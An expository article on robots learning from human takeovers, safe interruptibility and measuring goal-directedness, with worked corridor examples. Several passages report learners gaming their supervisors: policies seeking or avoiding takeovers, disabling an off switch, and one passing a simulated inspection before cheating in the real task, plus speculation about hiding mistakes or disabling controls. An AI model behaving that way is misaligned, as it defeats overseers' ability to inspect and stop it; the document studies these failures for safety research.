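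In a constructed calculation for the corridor, with γ at 0.9 and zero reward, the robot wanders among cells 1, 2 and 3. If the program treats a docked robot as still free to choose among three idle moves, the robot steps into the dock about 40 percent of the time when it is in cell 3. If docking ends the episode, and with it any further entropy bonus, the robot does so about once in 5,600 times. The whole difference comes from how the program handles the end of an episode, though an observer might conclude that the robot in the second case dislikes the dock.

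Suppose the old policy went right 80 percent of the time in every cell and split the rest equally between staying and going left. The pull towards the old policy then produces a new one that is nearly the same but leaves out the forbidden step. The robot goes right about 90 percent of the time from cell 1 and 81 percent from cell 2, so it soon docks. If the old policy had mostly stayed put instead, the new one would also mostly stay put.

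When training uses only the fact that takeovers happened, any aim the robot has beyond avoiding them must come from its earlier training. The reward log π₀ is weak evidence of such an aim, because it describes the old policy's habits whether or not they served a purpose. Pronovost and colleagues prove that every policy is the best one for the reward made from its own log-probabilities, provided that training includes the matching entropy bonus. This is as true of a policy with random settings as of one that learned to dock from a thousand demonstrations.

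The choice of extra term also affects safety. A pull towards the old policy, however strong, never makes takeovers more frequent than they were under that policy, but an entropy bonus can if it is too strong. If the face contains more than one visitation distribution, any method of choosing a policy will, under some true reward, pick one that is not the best available.

These results do not cover training that also copies corrections. Corrections can help select a policy from the face, as the long takeover did in the corridor, so how much they help depends on how people make them.

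### A lunar lander that never lands

Pronovost and colleagues tested the theory on *Lunar Lander*, a simple video game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. They trained an expert on the game's score, cloned it to get starting policies of varying quality, and then hid the score. The supervisor was a program with an emergency stop.

In one test, the supervisor stopped the craft only when it was descending too fast near the ground. Policies trained with both methods learned to avoid the stops, but RIFT's landed, while RLIF's stayed too far from the ground to trigger one. RLIF's behaviour also varied widely between training runs, as expected when many policies satisfy the objective equally well.

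RLIF's training also began from a cloned policy, but its objective did not require the craft to keep to what that policy had learned. An aim from earlier training therefore lasts only if the later training protects it.

RIFT's results also depended on what the supervisor objected to. When the supervisor reacted only to sideways motion, some RIFT policies crashed into the ground, a danger those takeovers did not cover. In another test, the supervisor objected even to the expert's normal speed of descent. RIFT then learned to approach very slowly and sometimes to circle back for a second attempt, which neither the expert nor the starting policy had done. When takeovers block the usual way of reaching an aim, a policy can therefore learn another way to reach it.

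A second group of supervisors watched every state, not only the dangerous ones, and stepped in whenever the value of the craft's action was below that of the best action by more than a set threshold. Lower thresholds made supervisors stricter and more informative. RLIF did well with strict supervisors and worse with more tolerant ones. RIFT improved the starting policy across the range of thresholds, and its advantage was largest with tolerant supervisors and good starting policies. The pattern was similar for a simulated two-legged walker and a running robot called Half Cheetah. With RLIF, Half Cheetah bounced up and down while moving forward slowly.

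Pronovost and colleagues tested the theorem most directly in a case where RIFT should fail. They trained a starting policy from scratch on only takeovers and an entropy bonus. The policy landed nearly half the time, but according to the theory it contained no information about the task beyond what the takeovers had supplied. RIFT barely changed its success rate, which supports the explanation that RIFT's usual advantage comes from the knowledge in the starting policy.

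All of these supervisors were simulated, and the ones with thresholds judged actions by values learned from the game's true score. Like the walker's supervisor in the RLIF tests, they could convey a great deal of information through timing alone. A human supervisor may reveal less, or different things.

### When people take over

*Q-OIL* provides the most detailed evidence on real supervisors. Eight people each supervised a simulated robot arm on three object-handling tasks, producing about 200,000 recorded steps in total. To judge the quality of each action, the researchers separately trained a strong reference policy and its value function for each task.

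When people took over, the robot's current action was about as good, relative to the best one, as at other times, but the value of the robot's situation had usually levelled off or fallen over the preceding steps. This pattern held for every participant and task. However, the study's protocol asked participants to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, so some of this may reflect the instructions.

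*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) starts from the observation that people tend to take over when a robot has trouble entering a bottleneck, such as a narrow opening, and hand back control once it is through. This older account fits the finding above, since a robot is likely to stall at a bottleneck.

A supervisor who reacts to stalled progress can be far more informative than one who guards against a single danger. Suppose the corridor supervisor takes over whenever the robot is no closer to the dock than it was three steps earlier. Waiting and pacing now trigger takeovers. Among policies that look only at the current cell, going straight to the dock is the only one that never triggers a takeover. A robot with a memory could also avoid takeovers while dawdling for two steps at a time.

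The corrections in *Q-OIL* were less helpful than this suggests. *Q-OIL* estimated that the task would take, on average, 3.16 times as long after a person's correction as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times as long for ordinary demonstrations. About 30 percent of takeovers left the robot further from success than before. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 percent of corrections.

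Corrections also often followed a different solution from the one the robot eventually learned. A robot can pick up some objects from the left or the right, and a supervisor who can't see the whole policy may steer it towards the right while it is learning to grasp from the left. In the states where the human made corrections, the finished policy preferred other actions, with values at least as high as those of the human's actions. So a correction towards one grasp doesn't show that the supervisor would have objected to the other.

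*Q-OIL* can tolerate such corrections because its robot also receives a reward for completing the task. How the people behaved is still relevant to robots without a task reward, but the method's success is not evidence that takeovers alone would have been enough.

### What silence means

Supervisors are silent for most of a session, so what a program learns depends heavily on how the training rule treats silence. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) treats it as feedback, turning both silence and takeovers into constraints on the values that the program learns. In driving tests, the program learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of human control.

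Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, give a more detailed model of what a silent supervisor is thinking. She has an action in mind, a_h, and some expectation of what the robot will do. She has to decide before she sees the robot's action. The probability that she takes over is

Φ( Q(s,a_h) − average Q(s,a′) − c )

The average is over the actions a′ that she expects from the robot, and c is the effort of stepping in. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. She therefore takes over more often than not when her own action would be better than the robot's expected action by more than c. In the paper's example, a robot moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a worktop. People are more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because more is at stake.

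In this model, a supervisor's silence means that the robot seemed good enough to leave alone. In cell 2 of the corridor, going right is worth 0.9 and going left 0.73. A supervisor may prefer right and still let the robot go left, because a loss of 0.17 is not worth the effort of taking over. Her silence also depends on what she expects the robot to do, so if she trusts a robot that is about to make an unusual mistake, she will stay silent when it happens.

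MILE needs no reward function. It assumes that the supervisor chooses better actions exponentially more often, so it can replace differences in Q with differences in the log-probabilities of her actions. One neural network learns her policy, which becomes the robot's, and another learns what she expects the robot to do. Training adjusts both networks to maximize the probability of when she took over and when she did not, so the steps where she did not intervene also change the policy. On a real robot arm fitting a block through a hole, this produced 80 percent success after four rounds of three attempts.

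With ten participants on the same task, the model predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always predicting silence. But it assumes people have an accurate picture of the robot and ignores their habit of waiting to see whether the robot recovers. Engineers also have to set c by hand for each task. The choice of c matters because silence could mean that the action was good enough for a supervisor who steps in readily, or that it was mediocre and the supervisor found stepping in a nuisance.

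People also don't take over for reasons the model leaves out. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched a simulated robot explore tunnels. Novices stepped in earlier than experienced operators, who gave the robot time to free itself, though the comparison is rough because only five participants counted as experienced. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck, because it sometimes found its own way out. In one scenario, the robot chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short, unexplored one, and only a few people noticed and corrected it.

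Distraction has a similar effect. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), participants classified objects while supervising a robot and found it hard to divide their attention. They relied mainly on visible cues, such as the robot stopping, slowing down or returning to places it had already explored. A robot that moves quickly in the wrong direction gives none of these cues.

Whether missed mistakes change what the robot may end up doing depends on whether the supervisor ever catches mistakes of that kind. If she misses nine out of ten mistakes at random, every mistake still has some chance of provoking a takeover, so the set of takeover-free policies stays the same and the program only needs more data to find it. If she never notices a certain kind of mistake, policies that make it join the set, and more supervision by her won't remove them. The inefficient tunnel comes close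 to this second case.

Pronovost and colleagues tested random misses in the lunar lander. When the supervisor missed 99 percent of the steps at which she should have intervened, RIFT still succeeded 95 percent of the time. RLIF's success rate fell from 66 to 20 percent, with large differences between runs. Random misses may leave the set of policies without takeovers unchanged, but a method that learns only from takeovers can struggle with such a supervisor.

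### Takeovers that come late

Zhu and colleagues saw the human supervisors in their driving tests delay takeovers without meaning to. Some didn't react in time, some waited to see whether the car would recover, and some took the wheel too late to prevent a crash. Supervisors were also supposed to tolerate more error as the policy improved, which encouraged delay.

In their simulated motorway test, they compared their own method, which allows for delay, with Spencer and colleagues' method and with HG-DAgger, which copies corrections and ignores silence:

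| Method | Drives that ended in a crash or off the road | Average distance (simulator units) |
|---|---|---|
| Spencer and colleagues | 100% | 130 |
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 510 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 34% | 928 |

Zhu and colleagues attribute the first result to treating the absence of a takeover as approval. The program learned to favour states where no one had taken over, including some where the car was already heading into danger. At a roundabout and an intersection, though, cars trained with the same method crashed no more often than those trained with HG-DAgger, so the harm from this assumption depends on the situation.

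A policy trained on late corrections also learns to recover from trouble better than it learns to avoid it, as with the robot that veered towards a tree. To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid using HG-DAgger, with a program as the supervisor, on equal amounts of data from takeovers with prompt, average and late timing. The average reward was 4,165 for prompt takeovers, 3,714 for average and 3,343 for late. Attempts ended early about three times as often with late takeovers as with prompt ones.

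Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people, who could push a robot arm off its course as it carried blocks to matching holes. Many waited until the end of the movement, and early corrections made up only 6.5 percent of the data. When people intervened depended on the whole preceding movement. A model that combined seven features of the motion, such as its direction and smoothness, predicted the timing better than a model based only on the movement's efficiency.

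When people stepped in before the last part of the movement, the timing and the first push together revealed the intended hole better than either did alone. Once the analysis included corrections from that last part, adding the timing made the estimate worse. But those participants usually pushed the gripper almost all the way to the hole before letting go, so the release point almost completely identified the hole they wanted. When a driver swerves round a tree and hands back control on a clear stretch of road, the handover point doesn't reveal her destination in this way.

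## Whether the policy comes to seek, avoid or ignore takeovers

A takeover gives the program information about what the supervisor wants, but the policy can also cause or prevent takeovers. Some training rules reward takeovers, some penalise them, and others assign them no reward value. The choice of rule can lead to behaviour that the engineers did not intend.

### When a takeover pays

In a preliminary experiment, Peng, Mo and colleagues tried a simpler rule than PVP. Every step under human control earned a reward of +1, and the program maximised the long-run sum of these rewards. The policy learned nothing useful, however much the human helped. The researchers attribute this to a loophole that let the policy collect the reward by misbehaving constantly, which kept the human at the controls.

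The arithmetic supports this explanation. With γ at 0.9, a takeover lasting ten steps is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹ ≈ 6.5

A policy that drives well enough never to need help earns 0. Even a takeover still ten steps away is worth about 2.3, so steering towards trouble well in advance gives a higher sum.

Suppose the same reward applies in the corridor, the supervisor uses the long takeover, and the program credits the robot's proposals with whatever follows them. Going left twice from cell 2 is then worth 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 2.44, and walking to the dock unaided is worth 0. The robot would reach the dock in every supervised session, always with help, but on its own it would walk to the top of the stairs.

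PVP removes most of this incentive by using +1 as a target for an action's score, not as a reward to add up. Ten demonstrated steps in a row score about 1 each, and a move scores the same whether the supervisor or the robot performs it. The robot can still be somewhat drawn to the place of the takeover. After the short takeover, the corridor robot kept returning to the cell beside the stairs, but it turned back by itself each time.

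HACO can have the same problem without any explicit reward for takeovers. Li and colleagues point out that its proxy value describes the human and the machine driving together, so the policy can get credit for recoveries that the human performs. HACO includes a separate takeover cost to counteract this. When they removed the cost, the car drove straight towards the edge of the road in tests with no supervisor to steer it back, and its success rate fell from 0.83 to 0.00.

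Li and colleagues conclude that the car had learned to abuse the human's help. It is less clear why, because HACO still lowered the score of each overridden action, which should have discouraged the final swerve. The supervisor's steering near the edge had high scores, and the car may have been drawn there because those scores spread to the steps that led there. Unlike the corridor robot, the car had apparently not learned to recover by itself.

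This variant had only one run, with one human supervisor, so its exact success rate of zero means little. Even the full version of HACO did much worse in the later test with a keyboard. The car's direction is more informative, because a score inflated by rescues would lead the car to drive that way.

### Keeping a bonus from spreading

*Q-OIL* pays the robot for takeovers on purpose. Its bonus, b, for every step under human control encourages the robot to explore the kinds of behaviour that people demonstrate. The two value functions that keep the bonus from spreading are known as critics. The task critic learns from the task reward alone, with the usual target:

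r + γQ_task(s′,a′)

The optimistic critic, which the policy uses to choose actions, has the target

r + b + γQ_task(s′,a′)

The bonus appears in the value of the current step, but the value of all later steps comes from the task critic, which has never received a bonus. A step that leads to a takeover therefore gains no value from the bonus.

Suppose that b is 0.5, γ is 0.9, a takeover lasts ten steps, and success at the task earns 1. With a single critic, the takeover bonuses would add about 3.3 to the value of the first human-controlled step and 2.9 to the step before it. The mistake that provoked the takeover would then be worth more than finishing the task. With two critics, the bonuses would add 0.5 to the first human-controlled step and nothing to the step before it.

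In simulation, the researchers varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5. Success stayed stable with separate critics, but with a single critic it fell as the bonus grew. The bonus also showed no sign of encouraging takeovers in tests on a two-armed robot. While learning to put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket, the robot needed 17 takeovers with the bonus and 36 with a similar method that had no bonus. On a pouring task, people controlled 11 percent of the steps with the bonus and 24 percent without it.

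The separation is imperfect because a neural network that learns a high value for one situation tends to give similar situations high values too. The researchers acknowledge that the bonus can spread this way, and a situation just before a takeover may look much like one just after it.

### When a takeover costs

Li and colleagues also tried replacing HACO's variable takeover cost with a constant cost of 1, in another single run. In tests, the resulting car never left its starting point, so its success rate was again 0.00. It still did better than full HACO on collisions alone, averaging 0.42 per drive compared with 0.79.

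Li and colleagues attribute the car's inaction to late takeovers, which can make a constant cost fall on the right action and leave the program unable to work out how to drive. The set-up gives their explanation some support because the supervisor could also take over when the car did nothing useful, so parking would have been an unreliable way to avoid takeovers. The car may also have learned to avoid takeovers by doing nothing, and one run cannot separate the two effects.

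In another single run, the supervisor took over less often but drove for longer each time, and success fell to 0.40. Long takeovers helped PVP in the corridor because they supplied labels along the whole route. They hurt HACO, where fewer takeovers also mean the program receives the takeover cost less often. How long a supervisor should keep the controls therefore depends partly on the training rule.

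A policy penalised for takeovers can lower its takeover count by no longer making the mistakes that provoke them, as the engineer hopes, or by avoiding any situation in which the supervisor would react, as the hovering lander did. A more capable policy might hide its mistakes or disable the supervisor's controls. The count would fall in all these cases, so the engineer also has to check whether the robot still does its job and whether the supervisor can still see and stop it.

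### Learners that disregard interruptions

A robot that will eventually work alone would often do best to learn the task as if nobody were ever going to interrupt. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* uses this idea to define a learner as safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during training, its policy approaches the one that would be best if no more interruptions occurred. Such a learner has no incentive to prevent interruptions or to invite them.

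"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, which is half the time, the operator has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. These interruptions make outdoor work less rewarding, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, although the operator only wanted to keep it dry.

One of their proofs uses a smaller example. A robot can earn 0.9 per step by staying in the first of two places, or 1 per step by moving between them. With γ at 0.5, the long-run sums are 1.8 for staying and 2 for moving, so moving is better. But if the operator interrupts at least half the time when the robot is in the second place, and makes it take an action that earns 0, moving is worth at most 1.75. A learner that takes the interruptions into account will then stay in the first place forever.

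Whether a learner takes interruptions into account can depend on one term in its update rule. Q-learning uses the score of the best action available in the next state. An interruption in that state changes what happens next, but not which action has the best score. A related method called Sarsa uses the score of the action actually taken next, even if the operator chose it, so frequent interruptions lower the value of the steps that lead to them. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it uses the action its own policy would have chosen next.

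The proof for Q-learning requires a finite number of states and a robot that keeps trying every action in every state forever. The operator therefore can't interrupt every time. The probability of an interruption has to start below 1 and may approach 1 only gradually. The corridor supervisor breaks this condition because she stops every attempt to go left from cell 1. To meet it, she could never entirely stop letting the robot walk to the top of the stairs. Real supervisors take over to prevent such moves, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to them.

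More complex learners can also ignore interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker version of the result for an idealised program that can learn to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They leave open whether the same is possible for methods that search directly for a policy with a high total reward.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the analysis to such methods. Their model, the modified-action Markov decision process, adds one function to the usual description of a reinforcement learning problem:

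P(a|π,s)

This is the probability that action a takes place in state s when the policy is π. With no overrides, it equals π(a|s). The function can depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers a supervisor who inspects how the policy would behave in other states before letting it act.

They tested four learners on three small problems. In the first, a supervisor may stop the robot on its way to a goal unless the robot disables an off switch. In the second, the robot can drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its actions are random afterwards. The third has a real task and a simulated copy, and the robot can earn an extra point by cheating in either. When the robot enters the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation and aborts the real attempt if the policy cheats there.

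| Learner | How it values what comes next | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Cheating test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | best available action | no | yes | cheats in both tasks, so the supervisor stops it |
| Virtual Sarsa | action its policy would choose | no | yes | same as Q-learning |
| Empirical Sarsa | action that takes place | yes | no | chooses the simulation and cheats there |
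| Evolution strategies | total reward of the whole policy | yes | no | behaves in the simulation and cheats in the real task |

In the cheating test, each learner arrived at the same policy in all 100 training runs. Evolution strategies, which try many variants of a policy and keep the features of the ones that score well, got the most reward. Their policy passed the inspection and then cheated where cheating brought the most reward. Q-learning got less reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider it arguably preferable because it cheats openly, which lets the supervisor see that the reward is faulty.

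The first two problems show a drawback of ignoring overrides. Q-learning leaves the off switch alone and drinks the whisky because it treats its chosen actions as certain to take place. It doesn't distinguish a supervisor's override from damage to its own controls. If the engineer records the action that the robot chose instead of the one that took place, Q-learning treats the random movements as a consequence of the robot's choices and learns to avoid the whisky.

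The results on Q-learning apply only if the takeover itself carries no reward or penalty. RLIF's penalty and the failed +1 reward break this condition. Given such a reward or penalty, Q-learning would learn to seek or avoid takeovers as it would any other rewarded or penalised event. PVP comes closer to meeting the condition, because the loss that spreads its scores uses the best score in the next state, whoever is in control there. But all its labels come from takeovers, so the policy can still learn to value the places where they happened.

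### Copying without a stake in takeovers

HG-DAgger trains the policy only to copy demonstrations and corrections, so the policy has no incentive to seek or avoid takeovers. The loss gives a correction from a takeover the same weight as the same action from a demonstration. It contains no sum over future steps, so the policy cannot lower it by steering towards places where the human is likely to take over.

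Takeovers still determine which examples the program stores. If a policy often drifts towards the left kerb, the program will store many corrections made there. If the policy copies them well, takeovers at the kerb will become rarer, but only because the policy now acts more like the supervisor.

A policy trained by copying can still look as if it seeks takeovers. If the engineers also train it to copy the machine's own steps, including the seconds before each takeover, it may learn the whole sequence of drifting towards the kerb and steering back. HG-DAgger avoids this by discarding the machine's steps.

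### What "wanting a takeover" adds

Without the takeover cost, HACO's program learned to give high scores to actions that led to the edge of the road, and its policy chose actions with high scores. It is natural to say that the car wanted its supervisor to take over, but this description is useful only if it helps us predict something that the scores do not.

Li and colleagues' car kept heading for the edge when nobody was there to rescue it, which one might not expect of a car that wants to be rescued. The car trained with a constant takeover cost also stayed parked when there was no supervisor to avoid. Both behaviours are what one would expect from the learned scores.

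This evidence does not rule out a desire for takeovers, because the cars could not detect the supervisor. Their inputs described their own motion, the route and nearby objects. A car that wanted to be rescued but could not tell that it was alone would also have driven off the road. Driving behavior could reveal such a desire only in a policy that could tell whether someone was watching.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a different test, defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. If someone changes a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. By the same reasoning,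 Kenton and colleagues regard reinforcement learning as an agent while it is training a policy, but they generally don't regard the finished policy as one, because that policy no longer changes.

Suppose the engineers repeated the training after the supervisor stopped rescuing cars at the edge of the road. The supervisor's steering would no longer create high scores there, so the new car would probably not head for the edge. The car already trained in the first round would still drive off the road. On this definition, the training process sought takeovers, and the car merely kept the resulting behavior.

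HACO also uses two networks, a critic that learns the scores and an actor, the policy, that learns to choose actions that score highly. Kenton and colleagues analyse a simple version of this in which the critic predicts a reward. If the effects of an action change, the critic's scores change, and the actor changes only because the scores do. Applied to HACO, this suggests that the policy aims for a high score and that takeovers matter only through their effect on that score.

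Kenton and colleagues warn against concluding that the whole system therefore has no aim in the outside world. In their example, an analysis that treats only the critic as an agent wrongly implies that the system is not trying to influence that world. Likewise, HACO's actor and critic could together learn to bring about takeovers, although neither contains anything that could be called a desire for them.

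Their distinction between the training process and the finished policy is also less clear for robots that keep learning while they work. Ai and colleagues retrain their household robots after every 25 attempts. If the operators started responding differently to a certain mistake, the next version of the policy could adapt. A claim about what such a robot seeks would have to cover the retraining as well as the policy currently running.

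## The intentional stance: a goal as the best predictor of behaviour

Under Dennett's intentional stance, we can check a claim such as "the car wanted its supervisor to take over" by using it to predict what the car does next and seeing whether the predictions come true. This check needs only the policy's behaviour, so it works the same way whether or not the engineers trained the policy with a reward function.

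### Three ways to predict a machine

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considers a person playing chess against a computer and asks how she could predict its next move. From the physical stance, she would use the laws of nature to trace every electrical signal, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, she would assume that each part does its job and follow the program's instructions. From the intentional stance, she would assume that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, work out its best move, and expect it to make that move. By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was to treat the machine like an intelligent human player.

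The intentional stance fails when a flaw makes the machine play badly, or when the assumed goals and information don't favour any single move.

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) goes further, arguing that anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way really does have beliefs and desires. He compares the strategy with astrology, which also predicts people's behaviour from hidden tendencies it attributes to them. If astrology worked on some people, they would be "astrological systems", but as far as anyone knows there are none. Attributing desires to something is likewise justified only if doing so helps predict its behaviour.

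Dennett applies the stance even to a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "believes" the room has reached the desired temperature. But a short mechanical rule predicts a thermostat equally well. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests that talk of goals adds something when it shows what varied behaviours have in common. For example, an animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensations, and a physiological description would probably not reveal that the goal of getting food unites these behaviours.

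By that standard, the corridor robot that always goes right is close to the thermostat, because "go right" describes it completely. The lunar lander that approached slowly and sometimes circled back for a second attempt is a better candidate for having a goal, because "it is trying to land" describes both manoeuvres even though their engine commands have little in common.

### From behaviour to a goal

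As a procedure, the intentional stance takes a record of behaviour and a list of candidate goals, and returns the goal that fits best and how well it fits:

1. List the goals that the policy might have.
2. Decide what the policy can be assumed to know about its surroundings.
3. Work out what a rational agent with each goal and that knowledge would do.
4. Compare these predictions with the policy's behaviour, and with the predictions of a description that mentions no goals.

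Dennett's rule for listing a system's desires is to start with those it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. For animals, he relies on natural selection, which makes survival and food safe guesses. A robot's purpose comes from the people who built it, so the obvious first guess for the corridor robot is that it wants to dock. That guess correctly predicts the behaviour of the robot that PVP trained on the long takeover, but not of the one trained on the short takeover, which paces between cells 1 and 2.

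Several goals can also pass the test at once. In one of Dennett's examples, a mouse sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another. It goes to the cheese, which both hunger and fear of the cat predict. In the corridor, wanting to reach the dock and wanting to get away from the stairs can likewise predict the same moves.

### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the comparison in step 4 into a probability. They describe a system either as a device, meaning a rule that turns inputs into outputs, or as an agent, meaning something that pursues a goal and sometimes makes mistakes. If both kinds of description are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

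P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agent descriptions, and D is the same average over the device descriptions.

They tested this on paths through a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A path that went straight to one balloon was over 900 times more probable under the agent descriptions than under the device descriptions, which include simple rules like "turn when there is a wall in front". A path that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent's. The device descriptions were far better at predicting a path that followed the walls, though such a path might suggest a wish to avoid them.

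The agent description can also be the better one for a system that only reacts. Orseau and colleagues give the example of one of AlphaGo's neural networks, which plays Go at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would list a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. A policy trained by HG-DAgger to copy corrections could therefore count as an agent if its behaviour were complex enough and one goal summed it up.

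A made-up calculation for the corridor shows how much the result depends on the list of goals. Suppose the two candidate goals are reaching the dock and ending the run as far from the stairs as possible. A device has its own set of move probabilities for each cell, and all such sets are equally likely beforehand.

- **A robot that goes right three times from cell 1.** Going right is the best move for both goals. An agent makes the best move with some fixed probability, and averaging over every value from 0 to 1 gives three best moves in a row a probability of 1/4. The devices give each move a probability of 1/3, or 1/27 in total. The robot is an agent with probability 87 percent.
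- **A robot that makes eight moves back and forth between cells 2 and 1.** Half its moves are wrong for both goals, while a simple rule for each cell predicts them all. The probability that it is an agent is 2 percent.

Seeing the first robot make more moves to the right would never show which of the two goals it has, because both predict those moves equally well. PVP trained the second robot to seek out the one move that the supervisor had demonstrated, going right from cell 1. The result for this robot is misleading because the list of candidate goals leaves that one out. Adding it as a third, equally likely candidate raises the probability that the robot is an agent from 2 to 89 percent.

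### A goal for every policy

One way to avoid leaving out a goal is to allow every possible goal and belief, as *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) does. An attribution to a system consists of beliefs about its environment, which may be wrong, and an event that counts as success. The attribution is permissible if, were those beliefs true, the system's policy would maximise the probability of succeeding at least once.

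They prove that every deterministic policy (one that always responds the same way to the same history) is the only best policy for at least one such attribution. For any behaviour, the interpreter can attribute to the system the belief that it must act exactly as it does and that any departure would ruin its chances forever. The pacing robot is then a perfectly rational agent that believes it has to pace.

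Usually many attributions are permissible, and they can be very different. Li and colleagues' car drove towards the edge of the road after they removed its takeover cost. It could have wanted to reach the edge, or it could have wanted to reach its destination and believed that someone would take the wheel at the edge and get it there. Dennett's rule for beliefs somewhat favours the second account, because he attributes to a system the relevant truths that its experience has made available, and in training the supervisor did rescue the car. McGregor and colleagues' framework permits both accounts but cannot rank them, which they acknowledge as a crucial gap.

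The framework usefully limits interpreters, who might otherwise make up a new explanation after every step. If an attribution is permissible now, an updated version of it remains permissible after the next step. The update follows Bayes' rule and also assumes that the system has not yet succeeded. A system that wants to succeed at least once can plan on this assumption, because if it has already succeeded, its actions can no longer affect whether it meets that goal.

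Orseau and colleagues partly address the problem of tailoring a goal to fit the behaviour. Their general theory allows each description a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length. A goal that lists every move the policy makes is about as long as a device description of the same policy, so it has no advantage over it. This works best when behaviour is complicated. The corridor has only 27 fixed policies for cells 1 to 3, and naming one takes fewer than five bits, so a goal can't be much shorter.

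### Scoring a goal by its predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score each candidate goal separately. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the answer to the question of how much better someone could predict the policy by assuming that it pursues a goal U than by guessing at random:

MEG(π, U) = maximum over β of the average of Σ [ log π_β(a|s) − log(1/n) ]

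The sum runs over the decisions in a run, and the average is over the runs that the real policy, π, produces. In each state s, a is the action it takes and n is the number of actions available. The model policy, π_β, pursues U with a level of skill set by β. For a single decision,

π_β(a|s) is proportional to exp(β × expected value of U after a)

At β = 0 the model policy acts at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. It is otherwise as random as possible, so the only assumptions are the goal and the level of skill. Taking the maximum over β lets a policy count as having a goal even if it pursues that goal clumsily.

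MEG is 0 for a policy that acts at random. It is at most log n per decision, which a policy reaches if it is the only optimal policy for U. In the corridor, n is 3, so the maximum is log 3, or about 1.10, per decision.

Suppose that the robot that always goes right starts in cell 2 and makes two moves. There are nine possible pairs of moves. The following scores are constructed for this example:

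| Candidate goal after two moves | How going right twice compares with the other pairs | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| be in the dock | the only best pair | 2 log 3 ≈ 2.20 |
| be as far from the stairs as possible | the only best pair | 2 log 3 ≈ 2.20 |
| be as close to the stairs as possible | the only worst pair | 2 log 3 ≈ 2.20 |
| have caused no takeover | one of eight equally good pairs | log(9/8) ≈ 0.12 |

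The robot's behaviour is as goal-directed as behaviour in this corridor can be, but the score does not distinguish the goal of reaching the dock from the goal of getting far from the stairs. The tie between a goal and its opposite is easier to resolve. It arises because MEG allows β to be negative, so a policy that reliably avoids something scores as highly as one that reliably seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that giving a negative sign to the score of any policy that does worse than random would separate the two.

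The score in the last row would be just as low even if the engineers had trained the robot only to avoid takeovers. Eight of the nine pairs avoid a takeover, so going right twice is very weak evidence that the robot is trying to avoid one. MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect in a test on a grid with a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to three, the best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 16.8. But when their program searched for the best-fitting goal, the score stayed above 32, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal described it well.

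Mistakes can help to separate goals that perfect behaviour leaves tied. Suppose the robot is in cell 3 with one move left and goes right only 80 percent of the time:

| Other moves | MEG for reaching the dock | MEG for getting far from the stairs |
|---|---|---|
| stays 10%, goes left 10% | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| stays 16%, goes left 4% | 0.46 | 0.50 |

Staying and going left are equally bad for a robot that wants to reach the dock, but a robot that wants distance from the stairs should go left less often than it stays, because going left is worse for it. An auditor who saw this difference would still have to rule out a more mundane explanation, such as a motor that sometimes fails to start.

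Even the goal that best predicts a policy's behaviour may be a means to something else. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a policy can affect an outcome only through some intermediate result, its behaviour is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate result as towards the outcome. If the robot can charge its battery only by docking, a robot that wanted a full battery would score at least as highly for pursuing docking as for pursuing a full battery. This helps when predicting only the next few steps, but the score cannot show whether the robot would still go to a dock with no power.

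MEG also depends on what the auditor measures. If the candidate goals can refer to the policy's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, much as in McGregor and colleagues' proof. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by using goals about states of the world. The score also covers only the states the policy visits. A robot that starts in cell 2 and goes right never enters cell 1, so its score would be the same if its policy were to go left from cell 1, onto the stairs.

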